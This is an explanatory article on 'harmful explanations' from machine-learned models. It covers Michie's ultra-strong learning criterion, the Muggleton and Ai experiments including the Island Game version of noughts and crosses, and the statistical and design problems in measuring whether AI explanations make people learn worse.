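# Harmful Explanations: When a Machine-Learned Model Leaves People Worse at a Task Than Learning Unaided

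## What it means for a learned model to teach people

A machine-learned model is a program that has learned from examples how to do a task, such as choosing a move in a game or predicting which drug will work. People often want explanations from such a model as well as answers. An explanation is text or pictures, derived from the model, that show why an answer is right or wrong. One hope is that people who study the explanation will get better at the task themselves, but sometimes they get worse. Researchers call an explanation harmful when people who studied with it later do worse than people who learned from the same examples and correct answers without it.

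Suppose two groups learn a simple board game from the same positions. Everyone chooses a move and then sees the right one, but one group also reads why that move wins. Both groups are then tested on positions without help. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind, in which the group given explanations did worse on positions that take three moves to win. This is surprising because the explanations were correct, and anyone who found them confusing could have ignored them.

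Judging an explanation by what people can do afterwards goes back to Donald Michie, a founder of artificial intelligence research in Britain.

### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 Michie proposed judging machine learning systems by more than the accuracy of their predictions. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes his three criteria. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses its hypotheses in a symbolic form that a person could in principle read. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the training data.

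AlphaGo, the program that beat the strongest human Go players, is an example of weak learning according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning. The learning is called weak because AlphaGo stores what it learned in numerical weights that a Go player cannot read, not because it plays badly.

One example of strong learning is a rule from drug research, quoted in Michie's *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*. A program found the rule in test results for 55 drugs. Slightly shortened, the rule is that drug A is better than drug B if A has a small polar group of a certain kind at position 3 and some group at position 4, while B has no group at position 5. Chemists could argue with a statement like that. They reduced 59 such rules to seven by hand, and the seven predicted drug activity with about 85% accuracy, compared with about 67% for learning programs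 working alone.

People may still be unable to follow a model written in symbols. Michie's other example was a chess ending, king and pawn against king and rook. A program had produced a correct decision tree (a branching series of tests) for it with 83 nodes, which Michie called "an end-game theory for Martians" and useless to humans. Alen Shapiro, working with a chess master, rebuilt the same knowledge around eight intermediate concepts that the master named, so that the top-level rule fitted into a few lines of English. Endgame specialists who put questions to the new system felt that it exceeded their own grasp of the ending. Michie reported this impression but no measurement of whether the system improved their play of the ending.

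People learn even less from perfect play. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) used a database of the best move for every position in the chess endgame of queen against two bishops. John Roycroft, an endgame scholar on the project, sent thirteen chess masters and analysts one 71-move win from the database and asked them to describe in words what was going on. Of the three who replied, one found the play "very hard to understand", and another suspected that there was no organised pattern a player could use to find the manoeuvres in the right order. One of the paper's stated aims was to find a way for machines to teach such knowledge to human experts, which is roughly the goal set by the ultra-strong criterion.

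Muggleton and colleagues knew of no documented attempt to demonstrate Michie's criterion before their own, thirty years after he wrote it down. In their experiment, students applied a machine-learned rule for an invented kind of chemistry. Almost none of them could work out the rule unaided.

Under the ultra-strong criterion, the test of an explanation is how well people perform after receiving it, not the designer's taste. Researchers give the explanation to one group and only the examples to another, then test both on new cases. The explanatory effect is the first group's average score minus the second's, and it can be negative.

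Some writers call something an explanation only if it works for its user. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) takes this view, which would make "harmful explanation" close to a contradiction. Ai and Muggleton's group use the word for whatever the learner reads or sees, good or bad, which makes it easier to count failures. More importantly, the two also differ on whose performance should improve. The 2018 paper paraphrases Michie as asking for better "joint performance" of person and machine, while Muggleton and colleagues ask for a rise in the person's own performance. Somebody who copies a good program's answers raises the joint score but may learn nothing.

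### Rules a person can read aloud

The drug rule came from inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that outputs short logical rules instead of numerical weights. The user supplies background facts, examples the rule should cover, and usually examples it should not. The system searches for a rule that, combined with the facts, implies all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

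For example, a program could learn the grandparent relation from a family tree. The tree records that Jake is the father of Alice and that Alice is the mother of Ted. Jake and Ted, in that order, are a positive example of the relation, and Ted and Jake are a negative one. In plain English, one rule that fits is "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z, and Z is a parent of Y."

A clause is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". "Grandparent", "parent" and "father" are predicates, which name properties or relations. The facts mention only fathers and mothers, so a system without the predicate "parent" needs four clauses to define a grandparent, one for each combination (father of a father, father of a mother, and so on). If it first defines "parent", with one clause for fathers and one for mothers, it needs only three clauses in total. For great-grandparents,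 defining "parent" reduces the number of clauses from eight to three. Predicate invention means creating a useful intermediate concept like this.

CIGOL, an early program by Stephen Muggleton, had no English words for the concepts it invented. Michie and Hayes-Michie printed a session in which it was learning to recognise illegal chess positions. The user typed in two positions, each illegal because the kings stood diagonally next to each other. CIGOL found the same relation between the kings' ranks in both (4 and 5, then 5 and 6), labelled it "p39", and prompted the user for a name. The user typed "adjacent", and that word supplied all the meaning a reader would find in the rule.

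### The 2018 experiments

Muggleton and colleagues borrowed their measure from the reading tests that schools give children. They define the comprehensibility of a rule set, for a given population, as the average accuracy with which people can use it to classify new material after studying the rules briefly and without looking at them again.

Their first experiment tested what makes a rule easy to follow. Seventy-eight cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all with some training in the logic programming language Prolog, answered seven questions about each of four family relations. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", while others saw codes instead. Each student saw some relations defined with an invented "parent" predicate and others without it. Familiar names helped, but the invented predicate brought no general benefit. The strongest sign that the predicate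 helped came from the great-grandparent relation, where it shortens the rule most. This appeared only among students who saw codes and had not yet tried to name the relation, and the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09).

Students who named a relation correctly scored much higher than those who named it wrongly. For "ancestor", the averages were 5.75 and 3.08 out of 7. Muggleton and colleagues concede that the causation may be reversed, with students who could already apply the rule finding it easier to name.

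The second experiment tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The researchers disguised the grandparent problem as chemistry, replacing relatives with coded substances and "grandparent" with "exothermic", because they wanted a relation that people would fail to find unaided. They randomly assigned 43 Osnabrück students to one of two groups.

One group of 22 students began with the examples alone. Thirteen of them tried to write down the rule, and one succeeded. The group then took a seven-question test and averaged 1.76. Next they read the rule that Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, had learned from the same kind of examples, and they averaged 5.24 on a matching test. The other 21 students spent the first part of the session on an unrelated task, then read the rule and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower than 5.24.

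The averages exclude the one student who found the rule unaided and scored full marks both times. That is a questionable choice in a study of unaided learning, but including that student would only raise the unaided average to about 2.0. Random guessing on the five yes-or-no questions would have averaged 2.5, so many students presumably chose not to guess, and part of the later rise may come from a greater willingness to answer.

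No group worked from examples alone from start to finish, so practice could explain some of the rise from 1.76 to 5.24. It cannot explain the 4.33, because those students had not worked on the chemistry problem before. A more serious problem is that people may have used the rule without learning it. The definition of comprehensibility requires testing people with the rule out of sight, but in the family-tree experiment the rule reappeared on the page with the first question, and Muggleton and colleagues do not report hiding it during the chemistry test. If the students could still see it, their scores show that they could follow a rule they had failed to discover, which is a weaker result than having been taught it.

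The design could hardly have detected harm, either. Students who average 1.76 out of 7 without help have little room to get worse.

### Working memory and cognitive load

"Ancestor" had the lowest scores of the four family relations, even though its rule is short. X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y. The rule is hard to apply because it refers to itself. A reader has to go down the family tree one generation at a time while remembering where the search began and which branches are left to check.

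Working memory is what a person can keep in mind and manipulate during a task. A well-known estimate puts its limit at about seven chunks, give or take two, where a chunk is anything the person treats as a single unit. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory. Ai and colleagues describe an early chess learner whose makers took the limit literally and capped each definition at seven clauses, plus or minus two. An invented concept can reduce cognitive load by combining "father or mother" into one chunk, provided the reader recognises it as "parent" and does not have to remember a label such as "p1" as well.

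Ai and colleagues expect people to make more mistakes when applying a rule takes more than working memory can hold. This suggests why even a correct explanation might make someone play worse. A learner who tries to follow it has to hold it in mind alongside the game position, and may end up remembering only part of the rule while having less attention for the board.

### How explanations came to get the benefit of the doubt

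Makers of expert systems, the advisory programs that spread in the late 1970s and the 1980s, found that customers wanted reasons. "The client demands explanations as well as answers", Michie and Hayes-Michie wrote. Demand for explanations does not show that they help people, however, and in 1983 William Clancey questioned whether the if-then rules inside a medical expert system were suitable for teaching.

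During the 1990s much of the field set comprehensibility aside because, unlike accuracy, it was hard to measure. As Muggleton and colleagues recount, definitions of machine learning came to be based on accuracy alone. Researchers who still wanted readable rules mostly assumed that short rules were understandable. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) criticises this assumption and cites Michael Pazzani's complaint from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. The paper's own crowdsourced test, covering four subject areas, found no preference for shorter rules, and in two of the areas people preferred longer ones. These results concern preference, though, and people may learn nothing from a rule they like.

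The success of neural networks, which are hard to interpret, then brought a surge of interest in explainable AI, the effort to make models' decisions understandable to people. Tests on people remained scarce, though Muggleton and colleagues cited a few. In one 2011 study, participants ranked models by how understandable they seemed. Another study from that year compared how quickly and accurately people solved problems using tables, trees and rules, and found that they did best with tables. In 2009, Brian Lim and colleagues found that telling people why a system behaved as it did improved their understanding of the system and their trust in it. Results like these concern how well people understand a model or how they feel about it, and leave open whether the same people would have become better at the task by studying examples on their own.

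Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) note in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* that there is still often little objective evidence that explanations help people. They also warn that people's own reports of understanding may depend on how well they already know the subject.

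## How harm is measured against unaided learning

Ai and colleagues write the explanatory effect as a formula:

Eₑₓ(D, H, M(E)) = Cₑₓ(D, H, M(E)) − C(D, H, E)

D is the correct definition of the thing to be learned (such as a winning move), H is the group of people, E is the set of examples, and M(E) is the rule that the learning program M produced from them. C is unaided comprehension, the average accuracy people reach on new cases after briefly studying the examples. Cₑₓ is machine-explained comprehension, the average accuracy they reach after briefly studying an explanation based on the learned rule. The learned rule is beneficial to that group if Cₑₓ − C is positive and harmful if it is negative. Otherwise, the rule has no observable effect.

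In the board-game experiments, the explained group also saw examples, although the formula does not mention this. Without examples, a low score might only mean that people learn little from an explanation when they have nothing to apply it to. Ai and colleagues translated the rule into English and pictures for learners, with some adjustments by hand. Clumsy wording could therefore make a good rule look harmful, so it is safer to call the explanation harmful than to call the rule harmful.

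Later papers tightened the definition. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, restore two conditions from the 2018 definition of comprehensibility. People cannot see the material during the test, and the new cases are a random sample. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) add that the two groups must be separate random samples of similar and sufficient size. They must be separate because a person can learn a task for the first time only once. The 2025 version also allows scores other than right or wrong. In its experiment on finding faults in electrical circuits, people chose which test to run first, and their choices were scored from 0, for a test that could rule out nothing, to 1, for the most informative test available.

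An explanation can be harmful even if the people who receive it improve. Suppose two groups both average 50% on a first test. After studying, the unaided group, which learned from the examples alone, averages 60%, and the group given explanations averages 52%. The second group improved by 2 points, but the explanatory effect is −8 because it scored 8 points lower than the unaided group.

### When a drop is large enough to count

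Two groups will almost never score the same, even if the explanation does nothing, because one will happen to contain more good players. Under a literal reading of the original rule, nearly every explanation would therefore count as beneficial or harmful. The 2022 paper adds that neither word applies unless the difference is statistically significant, which researchers can check with a t-test or a similar method. At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

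To continue the invented example, suppose each group has 29 learners, the size of the groups in Ai and colleagues' main analysis. Individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the gap that chance produces, is then

√(20²/29 + 20²/29) ≈ 5.3 points.

The study measured no benefit from the explanation, but the 8-point drop is only about 1.5 standard errors. With groups this size, a drop has to reach about 2 standard errors, or 10.5 points, to be significant, so the result does not show that the explanation is harmful. It also does not show that the explanation is harmless, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 18.5 points to a gain of about 2.5.

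Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. This requires a true drop of about 2.8 standard errors, which is about 15 points here. If the explanation actually lowers learners' scores by 8 points, the chance of detecting a significant drop with a study of this size is only about one in three. Any significant drop will measure at least 10.5 points, which exaggerates the harm.

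An 80% chance of detecting an 8-point drop requires about 100 learners per group. Adjusting for each person's first-test score removes some of the chance variation. If first and final scores have a correlation of 0.6, this adjustment lowers the standard error to about 4.2 points, but an 8-point drop still narrowly misses significance. Ai and colleagues' final test had five positions at each level of difficulty, so an 8-point drop at one level is less than half a position per person.

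### Three comparisons that all get called "worse than without AI"

An experiment measures the effect of explanations only if both groups get the same examples and answers and one group also gets explanations. Even then, the groups may differ in more than the text they read. In the 2025 circuits trial, learners with explanations also saw highlighting on the diagrams when they got feedback, while unaided learners did not. Any difference between the groups would have been due to the text and highlighting combined.

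Other experiments measure how people perform while using AI. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a task beyond the model's capability. Those using AI were less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. They may simply have accepted bad recommendations, regardless of the reasons given for them, and the result doesn't show how well they could have done the task alone the following week.

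In another kind of experiment, people practise with or without AI, and then everyone takes a test without it. This comes much closer to measuring learning. But a chat assistant can supply answers, explain ideas, correct drafts and save time in one session. If its users do worse on the test, it may be because they copied answers, and the explanations may have done no harm or even helped.

| Comparison | What it can establish about explanations | What it cannot establish |
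|---|---|---|
| Same examples and answers, with or without explanations, then a test alone | Whether adding the explanation raised or lowered what these learners could do unaided | Which part of the explanation was responsible, or how people would do with the AI present |
| AI help or no AI help during the task | Very little, unless one group gets recommendations with reasons and another gets the same recommendations without them | Whether anyone learned anything |
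| Practice with or without AI, then a test alone | Whether the whole package of help, explanations included, left people more or less able | Whether the explanations caused the change |

Studies often confuse these comparisons. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) examined 63 comparisons behind one influential meta-analysis of ChatGPT in education. Only 11 clearly used the same teaching methods in both groups. Another 19 clearly did not, and in 18 of those the difference in teaching favoured the ChatGPT group, which might, for example, get feedback that the other group lacked. The remaining 33 were reported in too little detail to judge.

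Fourteen comparisons did not measure learning directly, and often relied on what students said about themselves. Seven more let the ChatGPT group use ChatGPT during the final test. Among the comparisons with a proper test, the ChatGPT group scored significantly higher in 27, but only one of these clearly matched the groups on teaching methods, practice for the test and study time.

Much of this is poor reporting rather than proven bias. If every unclear case counts as a pass, 43 of the 63 comparisons pass. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, conclude that nobody can yet confidently credit the gains to ChatGPT, and that the published figures may be too low or too high. Losses need the same caution, because a drop in a badly matched comparison is weak evidence that the AI caused harm and even weaker evidence that its explanations did.

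### Design choices that create or hide harm

A test can be too easy to show any effect. Ai and colleagues ran their first three trials on noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect of explanations. They attributed this partly to adults already knowing the game, which left little room for improvement, and they disguised the game in later experiments to avoid this ceiling effect. A ceiling can also hide harm, since people whose understanding has worsened slightly may still answer every easy question correctly. A very hard test can hide harm too. In the chemistry experiment, unaided learners scored so low that a harmful explanation could not have lowered scores much further.

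Another way to avoid the ceiling is to analyse only people with middling scores on the first test, as Ai and colleagues did. Everyone takes that test before seeing any explanation, so using the same cut-off for both groups does not by itself favour either one. But this leaves fewer people to analyse, and the result applies only to people with middling first scores. Researchers should fix the cut-off in advance, or they may pick the one that gives the most striking result.

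Excluding people is riskier when the explanation could have affected the reason for excluding them. The 2025 trial excluded 6 of its 150 participants for averaging more than two minutes per question. A confusing explanation might slow some learners down, and this rule would then exclude them. Six people are probably too few to matter much here. Splitting the sample after the fact is a bigger worry. The same trial included a separate analysis of 56 people with high initial scores across three conditions, or about 19 per condition, which is fewer than in the invented example.

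The timing of the test matters because people can do well at first and then forget, as a student who crams the night before may. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, define learning as a lasting change in what people can do independently. They call for delayed tests, and for transfer tests, which check whether people can apply a skill to new problems.

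The definition of the explanatory effect does not specify a delay between learning and testing, and Ai and colleagues' whole experiment took about an hour. Harm found that soon might grow, or it might fade, for instance if learners need a night's sleep before a complicated rule makes sense. Effects can outlast a single session. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some students access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic. On tests without AI, these students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later.

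The test problems should be new, but how new they are can vary. In the 2021 board-game study, the positions in the final test were rotated and flipped versions of those in the first, so a learner might recognise one without understanding it. This favours neither group, since both took the same first test, but remembered positions could hide damage to a learner's general strategy. The 2025 trial also used problems less like the training material. People learned on electrical circuits and were then tested on circuits and on two other tasks with the same underlying problem, finding a blockage in water pipes and searching an ordered list.

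Explanations also take time to read. If both groups study the same number of examples, the explained group may spend longer studying, which could account for any benefit. Giving both groups the same amount of time may mean the explained group sees fewer examples, and any harm could come from the lost practice. The better design depends on whether learners are short of examples or time. Contractor and Reyes wanted to know how much people learn in a fixed time, so they limited everyone to 35 minutes. Of the 63 comparisons that Lawson and colleagues reviewed, only 21 clearly or probably matched the groups on study time.

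Ratings are easier to collect than test scores, but they can be misleading. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models grade explanations, and the explanations with the higher grades gave learners no advantage over unaided learning. Learners also misjudge their own progress. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports a significant mismatch in one school trial between how much students thought they had learned and how they performed. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students who had been allowed to use AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while those who had not been allowed to use it expected too large an effect.

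### The stock–formation gap

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes what it would take to measure such effects outside short experiments. Fan distinguishes the stock of skill people already have from the formation of new skill. Both can apply to the same person, such as a professional programmer learning an unfamiliar code library. Companies' records of AI use cover millions of conversations but do not show whether users could do the work alone. Experiments can test that, but the ones Fan reviews have at most about a thousand participants. Fan calls this mismatch the stock–formation gap.

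The framework uses a few symbols:

- Z is the assigned condition, meaning the kind of help the system offers, such as answers, hints or feedback on the learner's own attempts.
- A is the realized allocation, meaning which parts of the thinking the person actually does, such as planning, checking or correcting.
- Y is the immediate output, such as an essay written with the AI's help.
- K₀ and K₁ are what the person can do without the AI before and after a period of use, and ΔK = K₁ − K₀ is the change.

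Better performance with AI (Y) does not imply that a person has learned more (a positive ΔK). Fan analyzed data on 181 university students who scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams without it. Fan does not attribute the gap to AI, because the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes. The gap therefore does not establish that the students failed to form the skill.

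An explanation is part of Z, and whether the learner works through it, skims it or ignores it is part of A. The explanatory effect therefore measures what happens when researchers show people an explanation, which may differ from what happens when people follow it. If both groups start with the same average unaided score, the explanatory effect equals the difference between their average changes in that score. In the invented example, that is 2 − 10 = −8. Fan's K covers more than a single test score because it also includes how much people retain over time and whether they can handle new problems.

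Fan sets out four requirements for a sound study, based partly on failed pilot work. Outcome tests must be unassisted and delayed, and must include transfer. Researchers should assign the kind of help at random wherever they can, and measure how people use it. Of the studies Fan reviewed, three randomised the kind of help and none randomised how people used it, so students who ask a chatbot for explanations might do better simply because they are more motivated.

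Researchers also need to check automatic labelling of what users do against human judgement, and account for labelling errors in their results. One of Fan's pilots sorted work tasks by the first verb in their descriptions. The resulting labels agreed with those of human coders at only 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the coders agreed with each other at 0.80.

The last requirement is to use a simulation to work out the sample size in advance. The simulation should account for similarities between students in the same class, labelling errors, and effects smaller than those in trials. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which requires thousands of students. The 8-point drop in the invented example is 0.4 standard deviations. A drop of 0.1 standard deviations would be 2 points, and reliably detecting it would take about 1,600 learners per group, even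 in a simple experiment.

Fan also states in advance what would count as evidence of harm. People who leave most of the writing and checking to AI would have to do worse on later tests without it, with larger losses among heavier users. This pattern would have to appear at several sites and remain after correcting for who chooses to use AI this way. Experiments that randomly assign the kind of help would have to show the same pattern. Fan claims only that existing measurements cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

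## The Island Game experiment that first reported harm

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is a convenient game for testing explanations because a program can learn to play it perfectly and the winning rules fit into a few sentences. Ai and colleagues used the ordinary game in their first three trials, with undergraduates at Imperial College London, children at a German middle school, and people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. None of these trials found a consistent effect, partly because the adults already knew the game. The researchers also thought the explanations had overwhelmed the children.

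The team then designed a version of the game that people would be unlikely to recognise. In this version, explanations seemed to help with one kind of position and do harm with another.

### Noughts and crosses in disguise

The Island Game has three islands with three territories each. Every territory has one or more resources, such as water or fish. Two players, Blue and Orange, take turns claiming territories. A player wins by holding all of one island or all three instances of one resource.

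Noughts and crosses has eight winning lines: three rows, three columns and two diagonals. In the Island Game, the rows become islands, and the columns and diagonals become five resources. The centre square lies on one column and both diagonals, so its territory carries three resources. A corner carries two, and the middle of an edge carries one. Every position in one game therefore has an exact counterpart in the other. Because players don't need to see lines, the designers could put the territories anywhere on the screen.

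Psychologists had found that people can often reuse a known solution once they realise a new problem has the same structure as an old one. People are much worse at noticing the shared structure when the problems look different. Ai and colleagues therefore expected that few players would draw on their experience of noughts and crosses.

### What MIPlain learned

The explanations came from MIPlain, an inductive logic programming system that learned to win ordinary noughts and crosses as X, the player who moves first. It was a variant of an earlier program, MIGO, which learned only from positive examples. MIPlain also learned from negative examples, which it took from games it drew or lost.

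The designers gave MIPlain one concept that MIGO lacked, the "pair". A player has a pair when two of their marks are on a line whose third square is empty, which threatens a win on the next turn. In the Island Game, a pair is two territories on one island, or two instances of one resource, with the third still free.

MIPlain's rules, which its code page, *Machine learning of Noughts-and-Crosses using MIL*, also gives in plain words, amount to this:

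- **To win in one move**, complete a line.
- **To win in two moves**, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- **To win in three moves**, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair. Your opponent has to block it, which leaves you with no pairs. Then make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.

The two-move rule works because the opponent can block only one of the two pairs and has no pair of their own to win with first. MIGO's rule for the same positions was also correct but took more work to apply. It required a move after which the opponent cannot win immediately and the player can win on the next turn whatever the opponent does. Checking this means trying out the opponent's replies, while MIPlain's rule only requires counting pairs.

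The three-move rule applies early in the game. In a 2021 talk, Ai and colleagues showed an example with one X and one O on the board. Suppose X holds the top-left corner and O holds the middle of the top row. X takes the bottom-left corner, which makes a pair down the left side, and O has to take the square in between. X then takes the bottom-right corner, which makes pairs along the bottom row and the diagonal, and O can block only one.

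### How the experiment ran

Participants first learned the rules of the Island Game and played a practice game against a computer that moved at random. They then took a test of 15 positions, five for each length of win. In each position they played Blue and chose the move they thought was best.

Participants next worked through nine training positions. In each, they chose between two highlighted moves and then saw which was right. One group also saw explanations, in words and pictures, of why the right move won and the wrong one did not. Everyone then took a second test, which used rotated and flipped versions of the first test's 15 positions. Finally, some participants wrote down the strategy behind six of their moves.

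The published example explains a three-move win. The learner saw a sequence of boards beside the right move. In the first, Blue took a territory and got one pair, on Island 3. In the next, Orange took the last territory there to stop Blue completing the island. Blue then got two pairs, in water and fish, and Orange had none. The comment on the wrong move was just "Not enough pair(s)", and the learner had to work out how many would have been enough.

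Both groups learned what a pair was during the training stage. The unaided group therefore had the main concept in MIPlain's strategy and the correct answers, and lacked only the instructions for using that concept. This made it harder for the explanations to show a benefit, because someone who knows that pairs matter and sees nine solved positions has a reasonable chance of working out the two-move rule alone.

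### The results

Ninety online workers aged from 18 to over 65 took part. The main analysis used the 58 of them, 29 per group, whose scores on the first test were within one standard deviation of the average. The two groups began with similar scores at each level.

| Positions | Result among online workers | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | The explained group did no better than the unaided group | None given |
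| Win in two moves | The explained group scored higher than the unaided group after training | 0.028 |
| Win in three moves | The explained group's performance fell after it received explanations | 0.005 |

Ai and colleagues reported a statistically significant fall in the number of correct answers after training but did not state its size. They plotted the scores from before and after training without giving the averages in the text.

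The team also ran the experiment with 13 students from a cognitive systems course at the University of Bamberg. Several others dropped out partway through, which made the groups uneven. After the researchers selected students with middling first scores, two remained in the unaided group and seven in the explained group. The explained students' final scores varied widely, and no effect was significant. With only two students in the unaided group, one careless student could have changed the result.

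In their discussion, Ai and colleagues nonetheless cite the charts for both samples as showing harm on three-move wins, but they later say they observed no explanatory effect among the students. Only the second statement fits their results, so the evidence of harm comes from the online workers alone.

The experiment was meant to test two conjectures: that an explanation does harm when its rule is too long to learn, and that it brings no benefit when its rule saves no work. Ai and colleagues counted both as confirmed. Their evidence for the second was that explanations brought no significant benefit on one-move wins. This is weak support, because a small experiment can easily miss a modest benefit.

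### What people wrote about their moves

Ai and colleagues suspected that people had learned only part of the three-move explanation, and used the written answers to check. Thirty online workers, 15 from each condition, and all 13 students each wrote about six of their own moves. The researchers favoured wrong and slow moves when selecting them, so the selected moves were probably less accurate than the participants' play as a whole.

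The researchers graded each answer from 0 to 4 against MIPlain's rule. For a two-move win, "This move gives me a pair" earned a 1. An answer earned a 3 if it clearly stated every part of the rule in the right order. The example for grade 4 also explained that the move works because the opponent can block only one of two pairs. The researchers called grades 3 and 4 high quality. The counts below come from Ai and colleagues' figures for each group.

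| Group | High-quality answers, one-move wins | Two-move wins | Three-move wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, unaided | 9 of 28 | 1 of 33 | 0 of 29 |
| Online workers, explained | 8 of 24 | 2 of 37 | 0 of 29 |
| Students, unaided | 6 of 6 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Students, explained | 9 of 12 | 9 of 23 | 0 of 19 |

Ai and colleagues concluded that explanations improved people's descriptions of two-move wins. Among online workers, however, the groups differed by only one good answer, two compared with one. Most of the improvement comes from the students, nine of whom gave good answers with explanations, compared with four without. The grading also favoured the group that received explanations, because someone with a sound strategy of their own would lose marks for not describing MIPlain's.

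Nobody in any group gave a high-quality description of a three-move win, although 49 of the 86 moves they were describing were correct. People could evidently find many of these moves without being able to state the rule, so their written answers may understate what they had learned.

The three-move rule contains four conditions about pairs: you have one, then none, then two, and your opponent has none. Very few answers mentioned more than two of these conditions. Students were more likely than online workers to mention at least one. From this pattern, Ai and colleagues estimated how much of a rule each population could learn and concluded that the three-move rule was too long for both. In a 2023 talk, they summed up the harmful result by saying that "only a fraction of the explanation is learned".

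This is plausible but does not yet explain why people got worse, since the unaided group could not state the rule either. A bigger problem is that accuracy generally rose with the number of conditions people mentioned. If fragments of the rule were misleading, people who mentioned one condition should have played worse than people who mentioned none.

A fragment can even be useful, as in the position described earlier, with X in the top-left corner and O next to it. X has seven squares to choose from, and three of them win against any defence. A player who remembers only "make one pair" would choose among four squares, including all three winning ones. The fourth is the bottom-right corner, where O can block in the centre and make a pair of its own, and the game should end in a draw. So the fragment raises the chance of a correct move from 43% for a random guess to 75%. It could still do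 harm if it replaced a better method, such as imagining the opponent's replies.

The rules might also have interfered with each other. The two-move rule requires two pairs at once, which is impossible when X has only one mark on the board. A learner who had just learned that rule might look for a second pair in a three-move position, fail to find one, and choose badly. Because the experiment taught all three rules to the same people, its results can't distinguish interference from overload.

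Some mistakes had little to do with long rules. The moves that the 30 online workers described included 24 in which they had missed an immediate win. In an example given by Ai and colleagues, a participant could have completed Island 1 but instead stopped Orange from taking Island 3. When they gave this one move to Metagol, the learning program behind the 2018 chemistry rule, it produced a rule for blocking the opponent. They suggest that a future system could use such reconstructions to aim its explanations at a person's actual mistake. The example also suggests that some participants had not fully understood the aim of the game or were not trying very hard, in which case their three-move scores would be mostly noise.

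### What the p-value of 0.005 compares

The abstract compares two groups, stating that people taught with an overly complex rule did significantly worse than people who learned unaided. But the sentence that reports p = 0.005 describes a change within one group. The explained learners (MM) started level with the unaided learners, "but MM's performance reduced after receiving explanations of win_3", where win_3 means three-move wins. The result for two-move wins explicitly compares the two groups after training.

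Ai and colleagues may have compared the groups and described the result loosely. Testing their hypothesis required that comparison, and their poster on the study lists the explanatory effect for three-move wins as negative. But the results section does not name the statistical test or give a separate p-value for the difference between the groups. Taken literally, the p-value of 0.005 applies to the decline within the explained group, and the paper gives no figure for the claim in its abstract.

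The two comparisons can give quite different answers. Suppose the researchers ran an ordinary two-sided t-test on the changes in the 29 explained learners' scores. A p-value of 0.005 would then mean that the average fall was about 3.05 times its standard error. Comparing this fall with the change in the unaided group brings in a second group's chance variation. If the unaided learners' changes varied by the same amount, the standard error would grow by a factor of √2. If their average also stayed the same, the ratio would be

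3.05 / √2 ≈ 2.16,

which gives a p-value of about 0.035. The harm would still be significant at the usual 5% level, but only just. If the unaided group had also fallen, by a quarter as much, the p-value would be about 0.11. If it had improved by that amount, the p-value would be about 0.009. So the case for harm depends heavily on what happened to the unaided group, and the text says only that the two groups started level.

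A fall in one group's scores can have causes other than the explanations. People may have been tired by the time they took the second test, and fatigue would probably lower scores on the hardest questions first. Fatigue alone does not account very well for the fall, since the same learners outscored the unaided group on two-move wins in the same test. But the group given explanations had more to read, which may have tired them more.

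The 30 online workers who wrote about their moves provide a weak cross-check. Of the three-move answers they described, the unaided workers got 15 of 29 right and the workers given explanations got 14 of 29. Among the students, those given explanations did slightly better, with 14 of 19 right compared with 6 of 9 for the unaided. The researchers chose these moves partly because they were wrong, so the figures cannot rule out harm, but they do not add evidence for it.

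Anyone with the data could determine which comparison the p-value describes. According to the code page, the experimental records and the script that drew the published chart are in the project's public folder.

### Several tests, a selected sample and one game

The main analysis tested three kinds of position. If explanations had no effect on any of them, three independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time. A common, cautious correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 1.7% here. The reported p-value of 0.005 meets this stricter threshold, and would do so even if the three student comparisons were counted too. The benefit on two-move wins, with a p-value of 0.028, does not meet it. The harm would also miss it if the comparison between groups gave a p-value near 0.035. Ai and colleagues do not mention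 a correction for multiple tests.

Restricting the analysis to people with middling scores is less of a concern than restricting it to the highest scorers on the first test would have been. The highest scorers would probably have done worse on the second test even without explanations, because some of them would have been lucky the first time. Keeping only scores near the average excludes both lucky and unlucky people. But the selection removed about a third of the online workers, and the results section does not show whether the harm also appears when they are included.

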